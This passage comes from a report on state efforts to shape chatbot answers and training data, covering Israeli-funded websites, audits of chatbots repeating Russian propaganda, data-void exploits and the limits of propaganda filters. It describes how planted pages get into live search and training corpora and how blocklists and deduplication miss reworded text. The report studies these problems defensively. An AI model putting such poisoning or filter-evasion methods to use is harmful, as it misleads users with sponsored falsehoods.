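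Some of this marketing also targets training data. Common Crawl offers marketers a free guide on how to "stay visible in the crawl that trains them", while hundreds of news sites are asking Common Crawl to leave them out.

### Israel's contracts

The best-documented attempt by a government to shape chatbots' answers is Israel's, because American law requires people who try to influence the public for a foreign government to register and file their contracts. Several of the outlets that investigated this attempt are critical of Israel, but the contract terms come from the contractors' own filings.

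In 2025, Israel hired Clock Tower X, the firm of Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, through the advertising group Havas. Responsible Statecraft reports that the contract was worth $6 million and called for "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Most of its other terms concern human audiences. At least 80% of the content had to suit young people on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, and the campaign had to reach 50 million impressions a month. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* adds that Israel would judge the firm by "sentiment movement" in its audience.

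The Washington Examiner identified 11 websites that Clock Tower X had created. Paxpoint describes Israel's commitment to peace, Allyvia argues that the alliance benefits Americans, and Fact Signal presents itself as a fact-checker. Parscale told the newspaper that he was correcting false claims by Iran and that his filings disclosed everything.

An investigation by the news site Drop Site, which appears in the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), puts the contract at $46.5 million. Not all of that was for influencing chatbots. A filing by Clock Tower X (2026) lists $4.5 million for each month from April to October 2026, or $31.5 million in all, under "Digital Advertising", and does not mention chatbots. The rest seems to be the original $6 million plus a later payment of $9 million, a third of which was an advertising budget. The filings don't show how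 much of the money went to the websites.

A second contractor, the New York company Piro, ran a site called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. The site published 124 "research papers" totaling more than 560,000 words between August 6 and August 14, 2026, according to a Guardian investigation recounted in *Israel's flailing chatbot army* (Porath, 2026). None of the papers named a researcher. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes them as AI-written. Most of the titles are questions someone might ask a chatbot, such as whether Israel is starving the people of Gaza.

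According to Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza*, Piro's filings describe a $100,000 campaign to inform Americans about Israel, but don't identify chatbots as its target. However, Piro sells a service for placing stories in AI answers, and it built the site with a tool designed for the same purpose. Even spread across all 124 papers, the $100,000 comes to about $800 each. At $5 per thousand views, each paper would need 160,000 views to pay for itself through advertising. A government doesn't need that many views, because it isn't trying to earn the money back.

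### Did chatbots cite the sites?

Journalists have tested chatbots on both sets of Israeli sites. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes a similar test that NPR ran on a network of American political sites. NPR could not find out who runs or pays for those sites.

| Test (2026) | Sites | Chatbots that cited them | Chatbots that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
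| Washington Examiner, March | Clock Tower X | None | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude |
| Axios, April | Clock Tower X | None | ChatGPT |
| Drop Site, July | Clock Tower X | Perplexity, Copilot | – |
| Politico, August | Hanover Institute | ChatGPT, Perplexity | – |
| NPR, October | Fake local news | ChatGPT | Google's products |

Only NPR's test gives a citation rate. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those NPR collected, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published only 16 stories, all about the same candidate for Congress. ChatGPT probably cited it because few other outlets had described his plans in detail. The Israeli sites compete with thousands of reports on Gaza, but they can have few competitors when a question is narrow. Perplexity answered "yes" and listed Allyvia as its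 main source when Drop Site asked whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States.

None of the tests compared the chatbots' answers with those they would have given if the sites had never existed. Perplexity might have answered "yes" anyway and cited another source. Parscale's team told Axios that it was "seeing success" but declined to provide data. Israel Wullman (2026) reported in Hebrew for the news site Ynet that officials in Israel conceded the millions spent had so far produced unimpressive results.

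Clock Tower X's pages have a notice at the bottom that identifies who paid for them. When Drop Site asked five chatbots about the latest news on Paxpoint, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mentioned the Israeli connection, but Perplexity and Copilot didn't, according to Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026). A model trained on the same pages would be even less likely to mention the connection, because text extraction may have removed the notice.

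### Does this text survive cleaning?

Drop Site also found Clock Tower X's sites in Common Crawl and concluded that they were getting into training data. A site's presence in Common Crawl doesn't establish that, because developers discard most of the archive. At the survival rates Graf and colleagues measured, a network with a thousand posts would contribute 50 to 80 of them.

The Hanover papers might be more likely than average to survive filtering, because they are long, grammatical and full of references. But even if all 560,000 words survived, they would come to roughly 750,000 tokens, or 0.000005% of a corpus the size of FineWeb. That is one two-hundredth of the smallest share that Graf and colleagues tested on their small models. For now, contracts like these are a problem for live search, where a single page can supply an answer.

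Machine-written commercial text differs because there is so much of it, and the usual filters seem poorly suited to removing it. Older spam was often garbled or copied, so filters could catch it by its form. A language model writes fluently and can word every page differently, so removing duplicates doesn't catch its output. Visokay and colleagues measured the archive before cleaning, so their figures don't show how much of this text developers keep. The share of FineWeb that a scoring program rates as educational has risen since 2022, possibly because models write in the tidy, explanatory style of a textbook.

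### Falsehood and dilution

A page can harm a model by teaching it something false or by displacing better text. NewsGuard describes the articles on AI content farms as often inaccurate, so they can teach a model falsehoods. Paid promotion needn't contain falsehoods. Hanover Institute's *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT rejected an antisemitic conspiracy theory in answer to each of 20 questions, while Reddit's search mostly affirmed it. That article may contain no factual errors, but its sponsor chose the subject and left others out.

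Machine-written pages dilute other sources whether or not they are accurate. If they add to the web without replacing anything, every other source's share of the text falls by the percentage of the total that they make up. Visokay and colleagues' growth rates imply that they made up about 11% in January 2025, enough to cut a newspaper's share by 11%. Highly factual outlets' share of FineWeb fell by more than 40% between 2020 and 2025, so machine-written text can explain only a minor part of that loss. Blocking probably explains more. But the same calculation gives a cut of 24% by August 2026, and at the current rate it would reach a third by the end of 2027.

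Machine-written pages may also pass on wording from a model's training data. When a Chinese company asks a chatbot for an article about the national legislature, the article may repeat favorable wording that the model picked up from government scripts. The company then publishes the article under its own name, and the next crawler collects it as ordinary commercial text.

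## How often do chatbots repeat these sources, and why?

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that six leading chatbots debunked false claims from Russia, China and Iran about three-quarters of the time in July 2026. Other audits since 2025 have published rates from 5% to 57% for how often chatbots repeat or cite such sources. The rates differ mainly because some audits count false answers and others count any link to a state outlet. When chatbots cite obscure propaganda sites, the most common reason seems to be that their live search found little else on the subject.

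NPR, an American public radio network, ran the test with NewsGuard. They asked each of the six chatbots, with web access on, two questions about each of 15 false claims that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was neutral ("did this happen?") and the other assumed the claim was true ("why did this happen?"). For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and all six rejected the premise.

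NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, assessed it accurately somewhere in the text and reached the right conclusion. The remaining quarter therefore includes answers that were partly right. Meta AI cited a nonexistent report by the French magazine Le Point that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, and didn't mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph of its answer.

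The chatbots failed less often than ordinary search engines, even though NPR counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. One of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may explain part of the difference. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links did, and Bing's summaries failed to debunk the claims most of the time. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions.

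### What goes into an average

The debate about these rates began with a March 2025 audit in which NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network. NewsGuard gave each chatbot three prompts per claim: a question about whether the claim was true ("innocent"), a prompt that assumed it was true ("leading"), and a request for text that would spread it ("malign"). According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), the chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of the 450 responses, gave no answer in 18.22%, and debunked the claim in the other 48%.

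A third of those prompts imitated a propagandist, so the average doesn't describe what ordinary users see. For the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, measured how much the wording matters. He collected 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, in five languages. The answers cited Russian state outlets or sites linked to the Russian state for 11% of neutral questions, 18% of biased ones and 24% of malicious ones. The study used equal numbers of each, so the overall rate was

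(11% + 18% + 24%) / 3 ≈ 18%.

If nine out of ten questions had been neutral, with the rest split evenly between the other two kinds, the same chatbots would have scored 12%. The effect of wording also varied by chatbot. ChatGPT provided nearly three times as many Russian sources for malicious questions as for neutral ones, while Grok provided about the same number for each kind.

Audits also differ in how they count refusals. In June 2025, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims from the general news and recorded 94 answers that contained the false claim, 38 non-answers and 198 debunks (NewsGuard, 2025). Its reported fail rate of 40% includes the non-answers; without them, the rate is 28% of all responses.

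NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) found that chatbots failed 24% of the time when tested again on the Pravda network's claims in May 2025. That rate counts non-answers as failures. The comparable rate for March is 52%, because the 33% figure excludes non-answers.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that false answers in its general news audits rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard attributed the rise to live search, which led chatbots to answer some questions they used to decline, using whatever pages they found. If she is right, the rise is not evidence that training data got worse. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at more than 28% in January 2026. The recent audits use only ten claims each, so one claim that every chatbot repeated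 would add ten percentage points to the rate.

### The Harvard study

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, found a much lower rate than NewsGuard did. On April 22, 2025, the researchers tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 with 13 prompts. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned broad claims that major media had widely debunked, and five closely matched very specific stories on Pravda sites. Because chatbots' answers vary by chance and may vary by place, the researchers entered every prompt into each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

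Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the site to support the claim. About two-thirds of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation, but the rest presented the Pravda article as one side of "conflicting reports".

Alyukov and colleagues question NewsGuard's 33% figure because NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts or its scoring rules, used obscure claims, and did not separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard doesn't seem to have replied publicly.

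The two audits also covered different products. *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* (Shumlianskyi, 2025) lists the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested, which included less popular ones such as Inflection's Pi and You.com's assistant. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, Pi repeated false claims 57% of the time and Claude 10%, so the choice of chatbots can change an average a great deal. But ChatGPT's rate in that audit was 40%, so the less popular products can't explain all of the difference between 33% and 5%.

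Both samples are smaller than they look. Alyukov and colleagues collected 32 answers to each prompt, but repeating a prompt only shows how consistently a chatbot answers it, not how it would handle other claims. They describe their study as preliminary. NewsGuard collected 450 answers about only 15 claims, all of which it chose itself.

### The audits of 2026

NewsGuard found in spring 2026 that Claude, until then the best performer in its tests, had become worse at handling Russian claims. For *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) tested the free version in late April on ten Russian and ten Iranian claims. Claude repeated the Russian claims in response to 3 of 20 innocent or leading prompts and 2 of 10 malign ones, citing RT or Pravda sites. For the Iranian claims, the figures were 4 of 20 and 0 of 10.

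In NewsGuard's seven earlier audits, Claude cited Russian state-affiliated sources for 4% of innocent and leading prompts. If that were still the true rate, Claude would cite them for three or more of 20 prompts by chance about 4% of the time. The increase is probably real, though the calculation treats two prompts about the same claim as independent. In July, NPR also found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones.

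Marc Faddoul, who directs the nonprofit AI Forensics, suggested to NewsGuard that press coverage may have contributed. Search engines treat links as a sign of importance, so articles that expose Pravda sites and link to them could raise those sites' rankings.

Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that Demos, a British think tank, tested five models on claims from a single Russian source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenaries, founded this fake human rights group. The researchers took 50 claims from its articles, including one that Ukraine was using dead soldiers in meat products, and wrote prompts in English, French and German.

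In 16.6% of the answers, the models endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated the group's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected the claims in some way. Some of the models were old, and OpenAI replied that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers. Mistral also distinguished the model tested from its finished product. The Demos figures are therefore a poor guide to how the companies' current chatbots answer.

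In Germany, a study by Agora Digitale Transformation similarly found that chatbots, especially Claude, had cited a Russian disinformation network as a legitimate news source (OECD, *AI Chatbot Claude Cites Russian Disinformation Sources in News Responses*, 2026).

The highest rate comes from *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish American think tank. In late 2025, its researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, and found state-aligned media in 57% of the answers. Every prompt ended with "Cite your sources," which encourages a chatbot to list more links.

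FDD counts Al Jazeera as state-aligned, and State Media Monitor classes it as state-controlled. According to the memo, the chatbots directed users to Al Jazeera 52% of the time, so it probably accounts for most of the 57%. The chatbots cited other outlets less often. Pravda sites and the Russian agency TASS appeared in citations for 20% of the neutral questions about Ukraine, and China Daily for 20% of the questions about Taiwan.

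| Audit | Claims or questions | Chatbots or models | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 claims, 3 prompts each | 10 | Repeats the false claim | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts | 4 | Supports the false claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 questions in 5 languages | 4 | Cites a source tied to the Russian state | 18% |
| FDD, October–November 2025 | About 180 questions | 3 | Cites state-aligned media | 57% |
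| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | 10 Russian claims, 3 prompts each | 1 | Repeats the false claim | 17% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims in 3 languages | 5 | Endorses the claim or treats it as legitimate | 16.6% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 claims, 2 prompts each | 6 | Fails to debunk the claim fully | About 25% |

FDD's 57% and the Harvard study's 5% are compatible, because a chatbot could cite Al Jazeera in most of its answers about Gaza without confirming any false claims.

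### Data voids

A *data void* is a question on which little reliable text exists, so poor sources fill the search results. Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain why chatbots cite Pravda sites. None of the 96 answers to their broad prompts cited these sites, compared with 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's prompts and 20 of the 160 answers to prompts that closely matched Pravda stories. The researchers reason that if the network had successfully "groomed" the chatbots by flooding the web, its sites should have turned up in answers to all kinds of prompts.

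Their data support this explanation better for the citations than for the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, supporting false claims in 13.5% of its answers in each city, but nearly all the references to Pravda sites came from Copilot. At least 17 of the false answers did not rely on a Pravda link. Gemini may have found its false claims on other sites, learned them in training or made them up. The researchers consider invention unlikely because several chatbots made the same mistakes, but they can't rule it out.

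The study is also a weak test of grooming through training data, because the citations come from live search. A model could have learned the Pravda network's claims during training without citing its sites.

Propagandists can also exploit data voids deliberately, by picking subjects nobody else has written about. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, gives the example of false stories that President Volodymyr Zelensky used stolen aid to buy a superyacht called My Legacy and a villa in Tuscany. Few reliable pages have a reason to mention the yacht or the villa alongside Zelensky, and NewsGuard found that several chatbots repeated the stories as fact. Riddle, a site that analyzes Russian affairs, argues that the Harvard study doesn't contradict NewsGuard's broader findings. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that the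 Pravda network does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not other media have covered the subject.

The best evidence that a data void can cause the problem comes from a controlled experiment in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers picked 56 subjects with little reliable text on the web, published one page about each, and then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers. When the chatbots cited or used the page, they warned the user only 26.8% of the time. The results did not differ greatly between skeptical and enthusiastic questions, or between chatbots.

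Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, similarly found in a working paper described by NPR that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce. He and other researchers also found that including fact-checking articles in the training data may greatly improve models' answers.

A data void in one language may not exist in another. Mike Caulfield of the University of Washington told NPR that a chatbot had found and summarized for him a Turkish source, the only one that had debunked a particular conspiracy theory. Small languages often lack reliable sources. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) found little or no trustworthy Icelandic material for many of the questions it examined about a contested referendum in Iceland.

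Some citations don't fit the data-void explanation. When FDD's researchers asked for the latest casualty figures in the Ukraine war, which many news organizations cover, Claude cited Pravda. A Google search for the same question returned no Pravda page in its first 100 results. Reliable pages existed, so the problem must have been the chatbot's own search or its choice of sources. Maristany de las Casas also asked about well-covered subjects, such as peace talks and refugees, but found only two Pravda links in 300 answers. Most of the Russian sources he found were other sites, including openly Russian state media such as RT and Sputnik.

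### Did the model learn the claim or look it up?

News coverage has often confused training with retrieval. Despite its headline, Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard as saying that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data". The distinction matters because a developer can block a website from live search within minutes, but would have to retrain a model, at least in part, to weaken something it had already learned.

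The simplest way to separate what a chatbot learned in training from what it finds through search is to switch search off. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that in June 2026 the Institute of the Estonian Language released a benchmark that does this. The benchmark tested 60 models on 75 questions covering 14 Russian propaganda themes. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) adds that the questions were in English, Estonian and Russian, and that the themes include the status of Crimea and the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states.

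Anthropic's models took the top places, with Claude Fable 5 first at 95.2, and Mistral's were in the bottom third. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the answers and might be biased toward Anthropic's models, although Estonian disinformation experts checked its judgments. A model could also score high despite having a lot of Russian propaganda in its training data, because later tuning may have taught it to reject that propaganda.

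Live search seems to have caused Claude's failures in April. With web search, Claude repeated 17% of the Russian claims, citing Russian state-affiliated media, yet Anthropic's models led the benchmark, which tested models without search. This comparison is only suggestive because NewsGuard tested the free version on recent claims, while the benchmark covers long-running themes and its leaders include Anthropic's most capable models.

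A model can't have learned a claim in training if the claim first appeared after its training data ended. NPR's 15 claims all date from December 2025 or later, and NewsGuard's claims for Claude date from 2026, so those audits probably measured mostly retrieval. But a chatbot can also repeat a false claim because the user stated it as fact. If someone asks why Ukraine bombed a monastery, a model trained to be helpful may invent a reason even if there was no propaganda in its training data or search results.

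A chatbot's citations are a weaker guide to its sources than they seem. In *The attribution crisis in LLM search results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 14,000 real conversations with chatbots that could search the web. Gemini gave 34% of its answers without fetching any web content, and GPT-4o gave 24% of its answers that way. Chatbots also read pages they didn't cite, so an answer without a link may still depend on a web page.

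A link doesn't prove that the answer is based on the linked page, either. ChatGPT told FDD's researchers that Israel controlled "more than 50%" of the Gaza Strip, but the two pages it cited gave 70% and 81%. NPR also mentions research at Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries.

Base-model tests, such as the one DFRLab ran on Llama, also exclude live search. But they detect only wording that a model can recite.

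None of the chatbot audits put the same questions to the same model with search on and off. NewsGuard's March 2025 audit and the Harvard study can therefore identify a retrieved page when the chatbot cites it, but they can't show whether the other false answers came from search or training data. The Estonian benchmark tests models without search. Guerra and colleagues' experiment tests retrieval almost entirely, because the researchers had just published the page and no model could have learned from it in training.

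### The retrieval experiment

Li and colleagues compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R 35B and Llama 3.1 8B with and without text retrieved from their collection of state media. They used 720 questions, each asking a model to choose which country a disputed territory belongs to. The questions covered 251 territories, each in English and in the claimants' languages.

For each question, a program found the articles closest to it in meaning. It did this by turning every text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing the lists. If **a** is the embedding of the question and **b** that of an article, their similarity is

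(**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The program then gave the model the best matches along with the question.

The researchers varied the language of the articles (English, for foreign readers, or the country's own languages) and their source (one claimant's outlets or those of all the claimants). They tested four models, for a total of 16 settings. Agreement between the models' English answers and Wikipedia fell in 8 settings, stayed about the same in 6 and rose in 2. When the models retrieved Wikipedia articles instead, agreement rose in 7 of 8 settings.

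Answers in different languages diverged most when the model was given only English articles from the country whose language the question was in. For Llama and Command-R, the relative gap between answers in the language of the country that controls the territory and answers in its rivals' languages exceeded 100%, meaning that one group matched Wikipedia more than twice as often as the other. Li and colleagues suggest that state media's English articles may be more polarizing, and that models may adopt a slant more readily from English text, but they did not separate the two effects.

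Mixing articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages but produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. A chatbot that balances its sources could therefore give everyone the same answer, but one that differs more from Wikipedia's.

All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at judging a source. Wikipedia is also a questionable standard for this test, because retrieving its articles will bring answers closer to it. An answer that departs from Wikipedia isn't necessarily false when the countries dispute who owns the territory. The models had to pick one claimant, whereas a real chatbot can explain that two countries claim the land.

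The state media database included independent broadcasters as well as state-controlled outlets, so the results don't isolate the effect of government control. It also contained only state media, whereas a normal search would return private newspapers and encyclopedias too. The experiment is therefore closest to a search in a data void, or in a language such as Turkmen where state outlets supply much of the news.

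### Does blocking make data voids worse?

FDD argues that chatbots cite state media so often because leading Western newspapers charge for access or block crawlers. NewsGuard made a similar argument in 2024, when it found that 67% of top news sites asked AI chatbots not to access their content. Neither measured whether blocking changes what chatbots cite, and nobody else appears to have done so.

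The effect should depend on how many reliable outlets have covered a subject. Suppose *k* newspapers have debunked a claim, and each has a probability *b* of blocking a given chatbot's search crawler. If they decide independently, the probability that the chatbot can read none of the articles is

*b*ᵏ.

BuzzStream found that 71% of leading news sites block at least one retrieval crawler. If *b* is 0.71, the chatbot has a 71% chance of finding no debunking of the claim if one newspaper published one, 36% if three did and 3% if ten did. These figures are too high for any single chatbot, because many sites block only some crawlers and many retrieval crawlers ignore robots.txt. But even at a lower blocking rate, the chance would fall as more newspapers debunked the claim, so blocking could easily hide the only article about a local scandal but would hardly affect a major story.

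Blocking can't explain a data void that exists because no newspaper covered the claim. Alyukov and colleagues chose some of their prompts because they involved names, figures or places too obscure for anyone to have debunked the claims publicly.

NPR's audit offers some indirect evidence that blocking isn't the main cause. The chatbots it tested cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as search engines linked to them. Newspapers that block AI crawlers usually still allow Google's search crawler, so if blocking pushed chatbots strongly toward state media, the chatbots should have cited those sites noticeably more often than search engines did. FDD's comparisons with Google suggest a bigger difference, but its memo describes only a handful of them. Both audits used English questions about international politics, a subject many open sites cover.

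Researchers could use publishers' changes to robots.txt to test directly whether blocking affects which sources chatbots repeat. They could ask chatbots about subjects that only one newspaper covers, before and after it blocks the chatbots' search crawlers, and compare the change in answers with the change for newspapers that didn't block them. They could also test this without waiting for new blocks, by giving one model two sets of search results, one with articles from publishers that block its crawler and one without.

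## Can filtering keep subsidized propaganda out of training data?

Filters can remove known propaganda sites and many near-copies of known texts. They miss most of the state text that appears elsewhere, and the stricter ones delete independent journalism too. Nobody seems to have trained the same model with and without a propaganda filter and compared the answers, so the effect of filtering on a finished chatbot is unknown.

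### Blocking websites

A domain blocklist is the simplest filter. The developer lists websites to exclude, and a program deletes all their pages from the training data. This takes very little computing power, and outsiders can check the list if the developer publishes it.

*TildeOpen LLM* describes a propaganda filter in unusual detail. The model has 30 billion parameters and covers 34 European languages. Tilde, a Latvian company, trained it mostly on existing web corpora such as FineWeb-2 and CulturaX. In every language, Tilde removed text from outlets under EU sanctions, the Pravda network's sites, and sites that Latvia's media regulator has restricted.

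The team still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so it added a second filter for Russian only. It used topic modeling, which groups documents by which words tend to appear together, to sort the Russian documents into 200 clusters. It then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

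Tilde singled out Russian because most Russian web text comes from a country where the law restricts what people can write. Public opposition to the war in Ukraine carries up to 15 years in prison, and Russia effectively bans any public disagreement with the state's position on LGBT rights. Even private Russian sites therefore tend to give one side, so filtering out a list of state outlets can't correct the imbalance.

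A topic filter can't separate propaganda from independent reporting on the same topic. It deletes an exiled Russian newspaper's report on the war along with a ministry's statement, as well as much of what Russians wrote about war and history before the 2022 law.

The case for not filtering other languages is also weak. Tilde says that people writing in its other languages can express a range of views on these subjects. But those languages include Serbian, Turkish and Hungarian, and in the data Li and colleagues collected, state-controlled outlets supply a larger share of the pages in each of the three than in Russian.

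Tilde's team concedes that such heavy filtering may have removed some social and cultural nuance, for example from Russian forums. The team did not retrain the model without individual steps to see what each contributed (known as ablation), because this would have taken too much computing power. It also did not test the model for political bias, partly because no suitable test exists for most of the model's languages, and it warns that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. TildeOpen came second among four similar models across five general benchmarks, so the filtering evidently did not ruin its general performance, but it is unknown whether the filtering made the model less likely to repeat the Kremlin's claims.

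Filtering out every known Chinese government and news site would still miss about 88% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to state-coordinated news.

Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, tested a blocklist on Russian propaganda. In January 2024, the team used four search engines to look for material on 20 pro-Kremlin narratives, such as the claim that sanctions against Russia mainly hurt Europe. Trained coders read 2,183 of the resulting pages, in nine languages, and judged that 388 supported the narrative being searched for.

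The blocklist, which combined four public lists of propaganda sites, caught only 35% of the supporting pages. It did best in Russian and was nearly useless in German and Hindi. Of the pages it flagged, 57% did not support the narrative in question.

Of the 251 supporting pages that the blocklist missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news organizations, governments, international bodies or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German daily taz, which argued that sanctions had failed to hurt Russia and had backfired on Europe. A German columnist can reach that conclusion without Russian influence. Some of the missed pages are therefore ordinary political opinion that agrees with the Kremlin, and a developer might have good reasons to keep them.

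The coders often disagreed about such cases. Their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a third coder had to decide 16% of the pages that two people had coded. The rate was 25% for the claim that Russia's economy can prosper despite sanctions, but 4% for the claim that the Ukrainian army is weak because gay people serve in it.

### Judging the text itself

A quality classifier scores a page by its text, regardless of its web address. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe how this worked for FineWeb-Edu. A large language model first rated half a million pieces of text from 0 to 5 for educational value. A much smaller program then learned to predict those ratings from each text's embedding. It needed little enough computing power to run on hundreds of millions of texts, and FineWeb-Edu keeps those that score at least 3.

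None of these steps checks who published a text or whether it is true. A ministry's clear explanation of how a bill becomes law could easily score higher than a newspaper's report on bribery in the same parliament.

The share of FineWeb that scores at least 3 has risen slightly since 2022, even though outlets with high factual ratings now supply less of the text. This is weak evidence that the score ignores reliability, because those outlets supply so little text that their decline of 0.2 percentage points could barely change the overall share, even if all their pages had scored above 3. Stronger evidence is that the classifier never receives any information about an outlet's record. The average quality score can therefore look good to a developer even as reliable news disappears from the corpus.

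Content filters can also remove text that has nothing wrong with it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite earlier research in which filters for "undesirable" content removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities.

A developer could instead have a program judge directly whether a page supports a propaganda narrative. Tonneau and colleagues tried this with small classifiers trained on the coders' decisions and with general language models given only a question and the page. The table compares the blocklist with the best small classifier and two of the language models.

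| Method | Share of supporting pages caught | Share of flagged pages that were supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 35% | 43% |
| SetFit, a small classifier | 44% | 61% |
| GPT-5-nano | 76% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 73% |

The smaller language models often flagged a page just because it discussed the subject. For instance, they could label a news report on Russia's ban on "gay propaganda" as support for the ban. Human coders tended to make the same mistake. When two coders disagreed, a third decided in 62% of cases that the page did not support the narrative.

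The figures in the last column would be much worse on a real corpus. In this test, 18% of the pages supported a narrative because the team had searched for those narratives. GPT-5.4's results imply that it wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the other pages. If only 1% of 100,000 political pages in a corpus supported one of the narratives, then at the same error rates the model would catch 690 of the 1,000 supporting pages and wrongly flag about 5,500 of the other 99,000. Almost nine out of ten deleted pages would support none of the narratives.

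That calculation is too pessimistic for most of the web, because a model is unlikely to classify a recipe, for example, as Kremlin propaganda. But it does apply to pages about the war, sanctions or Russian politics, where careful journalism is most valuable and closest in subject to the propaganda.

Cost is less of an obstacle than accuracy. At a hypothetical price of five cents per million tokens, a language model could process all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb for $750,000. A developer could spend far less by using FineWeb-Edu's method, in which a large model labels a sample and a small classifier learns from the labels. The small classifiers in the *SWARM* test did poorly, which Tonneau and colleagues attribute mainly to having only 388 supporting pages to learn from. Half a million labels might produce a much better filter, but it would also learn the large model's mistakes, some of which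 could come from propaganda in that model's own training data.

### Removing copies

Removing duplicates also reduces what a publisher gains by repeating itself, but FineWeb's developers removed them only within each crawl. Li and colleagues removed the remaining repeats from their state media collection by keeping only the latest version of each web address. This reduced the English articles from 79 million to 21 million, but those in other languages only from 39 million to 37 million.

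The average English article therefore appeared almost four times. Li and colleagues checked 3,000 of the repeated articles and found that 59% were identical each time, while the rest differed slightly in headers, footers or layout.

Removing repeated pages would reduce state media's share of the corpus by less than it reduces the number of state media pages, because other pages repeat too. The share would probably still fall somewhat, since state media articles change less between crawls than many other pages do. However, FineWeb's developers chose a method that removes fewer repeats because models trained on a fully deduplicated corpus had performed worse.

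Comparing addresses also misses copies of an article on different sites. To catch those, a program has to compare the text. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a common way to do this with *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. With *n* = 5, the sentence "The council signed the water contract" contains two: "the council signed the water" and "council signed the water contract". Tilde's program treated a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word runs had already appeared in the corpus, and it deleted a document if more than half of its paragraphs were duplicates. There was too much English text for this, so the team relied on cleaning others had already done.

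A developer can filter out propaganda by using n-gram matching to compare each page with known government scripts. Waight and colleagues did this for Chinese, but they had more than half a million newspaper articles that researchers had already traced to scripts. A developer would need a similar collection for every government whose text it wanted to remove.

Matching also fails once someone rewords the text enough. If an editor replaces a random fraction *q* of the words, a five-word run survives only if all five of its words do, so the surviving share is

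(1 − *q*)⁵.

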